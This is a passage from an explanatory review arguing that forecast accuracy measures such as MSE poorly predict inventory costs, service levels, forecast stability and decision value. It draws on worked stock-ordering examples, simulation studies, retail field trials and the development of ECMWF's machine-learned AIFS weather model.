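$$C = h\max(Q-D,0)+b\max(D-Q,0).$$

Suppose demand over five days is 8, 12, 10, 9 and 11 units, an unsold unit costs €1 and a missed sale costs €5. The shop orders exactly what its forecast says:

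| | Forecast of 10 every day | Forecast of 12 every day |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 2 | 6 |
| Unsold units | 3 | 10 |
| Missed sales | 3 | 0 |
| Total cost | €18 | €10 |

The forecast of 12 has three times the MSE but costs 44% less.

The shop could get the same saving from the more accurate forecast by adding two units to every order. The fault is in treating a forecast of average demand as an order. Ordering one more unit costs $h$ if demand turns out to be no higher than the current order and saves $b$ if it is higher. The shop should therefore keep raising its order until

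$$P(D\le Q)=\frac{b}{b+h}.$$

With these costs, the order should cover demand on 5/6 of days, or about 83%. To find that order level, the shop needs a reliable forecast of the upper part of the demand distribution, and the MSE of a single-value forecast doesn't measure that reliability.

At Field Nation, the 95% prediction intervals contained the actual value 92% of the time for buyers with smooth demand but only about 74% of the time for those with intermittent or lumpy demand. The correlation between the ranking of methods by interval quality and their ranking by RMSSE, a measure of point-forecast error, was 0.39 at Field Nation and 0.89 on M5. Islam and Mohammed couldn't explain the difference.

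### Simulated stock costs

Several studies from 2026 feed forecasts into a simulated stock system and compare the results. In Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026), *Beyond Accuracy*, deep models cut the simulated cost. The researchers forecast daily sales in one food department of Walmart's Californian stores and applied the cost formula above, with $h=1$ and three values of $b$. The test period was 28 days. The average unsold units and missed sales below follow from the published errors and costs:

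| Method | RMSE | Unsold | Missed | Cost, b = 2 | Cost, b = 5 | Cost, b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2.909 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.259 | 4.521 | 8.291 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.677 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 2.157 | 4.182 | 7.558 |
| XGBoost, decision trees | 2.294 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.926 | 3.839 | 7.028 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 2.207 | 0.63 | 0.62 | **1.858** | 3.704 | 6.781 |
| Temporal CNN, a convolutional network | 2.260 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.888 | **3.674** | **6.652** |

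At $b=5$, the Temporal CNN's cost was 18.7% below the naive forecast's, but only 12% below exponential smoothing's and 4% below XGBoost's. Here, the more accurate models mostly had lower costs too. Among the deep models, the exception was the LSTM, which had a lower RMSE than the Temporal CNN but cost more at $b=5$ and $b=10$. The Temporal CNN predicted slightly higher sales, which left more goods unsold but led to fewer missed sales. This is cheaper overall when a missed sale costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an unsold unit.

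The savings wouldn't carry over directly to a real shop. The simulated shop ordered exactly the forecast, so even with the Temporal CNN it met only 63% of demand. A shop that lost five times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold unit would order more, which might change the differences between the methods.

Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, got the opposite result for spare parts. They took 20,330 real orders from a logistics company's contract and simulated how many it could have filled if each of 38 methods had set its stock levels. An order counted as filled only if every part in it was available. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders, with a rank correlation of −0.555:

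| Method | Rank by error | Orders filled | Stock relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 55.8% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small | 3 | 56.7% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 54.4% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 62.7% | 1.00 |
| Croston, for intermittent demand | 35 | 85.8% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA, for intermittent demand | 37 | 90.6% | 1.49 |

In 70% of months, customers ordered none of a given part. Croston and ADIDA keep forecasting some demand through those months, which raises their errors but leaves parts on the shelf when an order arrives. The simulation set the target stock for each part at

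$$S=\hat\mu(L+R)+z\hat\sigma\sqrt{L+R},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the forecast monthly demand, $\hat\sigma$ is the method's estimate of its uncertainty, $L$ is the six-month delivery time and $R$ is the month between reviews. The safety factor $z$ was the same for every method. A method that forecasts more demand therefore holds more stock, and Croston held almost four times as much as TimesFM. A company would want to know whether the extra orders filled were worth that expense.

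When Chin and colleagues gave each method the safety factor that minimised its own cost, the correlation weakened to −0.278 and was no longer significant. Even at the largest safety factor tested, two accurate methods, TimesFM and the weighted moving average, filled only 57–63% of orders, while the methods whose forecasts were too high filled 97–98%. Poor estimates of uncertainty may be part of the reason, because each method supplied its own $\hat\sigma$.

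The researchers also changed how Chronos-2 rescales its input, using the average of only the months with orders instead of all months. Its error rose from 0.831 to 0.948, but the share of orders filled rose from 54% to 63%, about the same as with the naive forecast.

The relationship between accuracy and service isn't negative on every dataset. The correlation between accuracy and the share of demand periods fully served for each part was −0.582 on the company's data, −0.173 on a public set of spare parts and +0.359 on M5, where zero sales were rare in the test period. Accuracy seems to be a particularly poor guide to service when sales are very sparse.

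*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) simulates both the demand, generated from failures of truck parts, and the stock system. It compares seven forecasting methods, none of them deep. Croston had the lowest total cost, at 740,000, although its MAE was higher, at 0.52 against 0.43 for the tree-based methods Random Forest and XGBoost. But Random Forest cost only about 1% more than Croston, so the result is weak evidence against choosing methods by accuracy. XGBoost cost 9% more than Random Forest, a more striking difference because their MAEs were the same to two decimals.

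One remedy is to train a model directly on the costs. *Business Metric-Aware Forecasting for Inventory Management* (Zhou, Arık and Wang, 2023) does this with a formula that combines unsold stock, shortages and swings in order size. In their simulations, training on this formula improved results by up to 54% over training the same recurrent network on standard error measures. However, the user has to know the costs fairly well, and a model trained for one set of costs may suit another badly.

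### Forecasts that keep changing

Swings in order size are expensive because suppliers have to react to them, and each company along a supply chain can amplify them. Frequent changes cause problems in other decisions too. Kim (2026), in *From Forecasting Leaderboards to Deployment Decisions*, used hourly traffic forecasts to choose which alerts to issue from a fixed budget. When there was no penalty for changing the alerts, the most accurate forecaster also led to the best decisions. When each change carried a penalty, a smoother forecaster did better in all 100 repetitions, because the most accurate one followed every short-term movement.

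Kim then looked for the same effect in 362 other comparisons. In 155 of them, the most accurate forecaster didn't give the best decisions, but none passed all his checks for a reversal caused by switching costs. He excluded 96 because the most accurate forecaster and the one that gave the best decisions already differed when switching was free. That makes sense for isolating the effect of switching costs, but those 96 cases also matter to someone choosing a forecaster.

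Forecasts can also change for no reason connected with the data, because training a neural network involves random choices. Klee and Xia (2025), in *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning*, trained each of several models ten times on sales from Walmart and from Favorita, a grocery chain in Ecuador. For each product and day, they divided the standard deviation of the ten forecasts by their mean. The table gives the median of these ratios and the level that the most variable 10% exceeded:

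| Model | Walmart, median | Walmart, top 10% | Favorita, median | Favorita, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 6.1% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 4.1% | 15.2% | 5.0% | 14.1% |
| PatchTST | 3.3% | 11.1% | 5.2% | 10.6% |
| TiDE, a feed-forward network | 3.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| Ensemble of 12 models | 0.0% | 4.8% | 1.1% | 4.3% |

For a product with a mean forecast of 100 units, a ratio of 15% means that the forecasts typically differ from that mean by about 15 units, even though nothing about demand has changed. Klee and Xia, who work at Amazon, report that such changes force planners to intervene by hand and can make them lose trust in a model. An average error over thousands of products can hide the problem, because many different sets of forecasts have the same average error.

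Among the models whose forecasts vary from run to run, the ensemble was the most stable. It was also the most accurate on the Walmart data, but on Favorita it was less accurate than Chronos and the separate deep models. Chronos always gives the same forecast for the same input, as classical methods such as ARIMA do. A company can make any network repeatable by fixing its random seed, but the forecasts still depend on an arbitrary seed. The study also leaves out how much forecasts change when new sales data arrive, which planners see in every cycle.

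### Averages of pointwise errors

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto object more generally to scoring forecasts by the average distance between predicted and actual values. They want researchers to also report whether a forecast preserves the trend, seasonal pattern and regime changes in a series, and whether it helps with the task someone needs it for.

A forecast with a larger error can be more useful if its shape is right. Suppose electricity demand is 10 all day except for a peak of 20 at 18:00. A forecast that puts the same peak at 19:00 is off by 10 at both hours, so its total squared error is 200. A flat forecast of 10 is off only at 18:00, so its total is 100. The flat forecast scores better on both MSE and MAE, but a grid operator who needs to know how much generating capacity to have ready would learn more from the mistimed one.

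Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto also recommend examining errors window by window. They plot DLinear's forecasts of oil temperature in ETTm2 for its best, worst and most typical windows. These look very different, although a single score covers them all. Some of the worst windows may contain sudden shifts or faulty readings that no model could have predicted.

The paper also argues, less convincingly, that pointwise errors penalise a model for deliberately smoothing over isolated outliers. But a forecaster can't see future values, so if the outliers are unpredictable, a smooth forecast will usually have the lowest MSE anyway. The paper also contains no experiment in which preserving the structure of a series led to better decisions. Its case for reporting more than averages is sound, but it doesn't establish which additional measure would help a particular user.

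### Field trials in retail

The most direct evidence would come from a company that used a deep forecaster for some randomly chosen products and its old forecaster for the rest. Published trials tend to change other things as well as the forecasts.

*High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 randomised tests of a new pricing system during sales campaigns in twelve European countries in 2023 and 2024. The tests covered 6.2 million articles and lasted seven days on average. Combined, they showed a significant 6% increase in PCII, a measure of profit, and no significant change in NMV, a measure of sales value. The company now uses the system for most of its algorithmic pricing in sales campaigns. Because the tests replaced the whole pricing system, they can't show how much of the gain came from better forecasts. They were also too short to show whether discounts merely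 brought forward purchases that customers would have made later.

The Chinese retailer JD.com tested a deep model for managing stock in September 2025. *ORPR* (2025) describes the 30-day experiment, which measured holding costs, how fast stock turned over and how often products were available. By October the model was managing 331 products, with what the researchers call significant savings. They compared each product with a similar one in the same category, matched by demand and stock turnover, but didn't assign products to the model at random. The groups could therefore still differ in other ways, such as planned promotions, and the result again concerns a complete stock system.

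Even randomisation doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a warehouse is nearly full and a new forecaster, used for half the products, leads to larger orders. Those products take space from the other half, whose sales fall, so the new forecaster looks better than it is. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) analyses this problem and proposes randomising over both products and time periods. It finds this design less biased than randomising by product alone when the forecasters differ mainly in how much demand they predict on average.

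### Why weather forecasting is different

Weather forecasting is the strongest example of a shared dataset leading to models in daily use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, publishes the ERA5 dataset. ERA5 estimates the state of the whole atmosphere for every hour by combining past observations with a physics-based model.

*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) turned ERA5 into a benchmark for global forecasts three and five days ahead. It provided the data on coarser grids that researchers could handle and reserved 2017 and 2018 for testing. The first neural networks were well behind the physics-based models. From 2022, larger networks such as Pangu-Weather and GraphCast beat ECMWF's main physics-based model on many measures.

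ECMWF then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it ran four times a day in a public test from October 2023. ECMWF (2025) put it into regular operation beside the physics-based system on 25 February 2025, and reported that it was up to 20% better on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones. A version that produces 51 forecasts to show the range of possible weather followed on 1 July, and ECMWF again reported gains of up to 20%, this time including surface temperature. Both figures are maximums. AIFS v2 came into use on 12 May 2026. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that its errors in wave height, measured against satellite observations, are about 10% lower than those of the latest physics-based system.

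The order of events doesn't prove that the benchmark caused the adoption. ERA5 probably mattered more, since ECMWF and most other developers trained their models on it. But WeatherBench was unusually close to practical use. Its task was essentially the one that weather centres already perform, and an ECMWF scientist helped design the benchmark. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) went further, with scoring rules that closely follow those of the weather centres. Its main baseline was ECMWF's operational forecasts, so a model that won had beaten the system that a user would otherwise rely on.

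On the standard Weather dataset, unlike on WeatherBench, models forecast from the Jena station's readings alone. A weather service would also use conditions elsewhere, because much of the weather that will reach Jena next week is still far away. Most companies can't copy the WeatherBench approach exactly. Weather services all forecast the same atmosphere, so a good score on global data is directly relevant to their work, but each retailer has its own products and customers.

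Even this benchmark differed from operational use in some ways. ERA5's estimate for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, while an operational forecast can use only those from the first three hours. This advantage lowered GraphCast's error by up to 5%. For a fairer comparison, Rasp and colleagues included forecasts from a physics-based model that also started from ERA5. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, by Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, describes a second stage of training for AIFS on ECMWF's operational data from 2016 to 2022.

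ECMWF later upgraded the physics-based system that supplies AIFS's starting conditions. When it tested the first AIFS with the new data, errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. Developers had to train the second version on examples of the new data before releasing it. A company that changes how it records sales could see a similar rise in errors, even if its model did well in every earlier test.

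Averaged errors have drawbacks here too. Pinnington and colleagues attribute the first AIFS's difficulty with small, extreme events to training that minimised MSE. The second version has more realistic air circulation, but Clare and colleagues note that this didn't directly improve its scores.

The published gains are also gains in accuracy, so they don't measure how much people's decisions improved. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares a machine-learning weather model with a physics-based one on several weather-dependent decisions. Some differences between the models appeared only in the decisions, and which model was better could change even between similar tasks.
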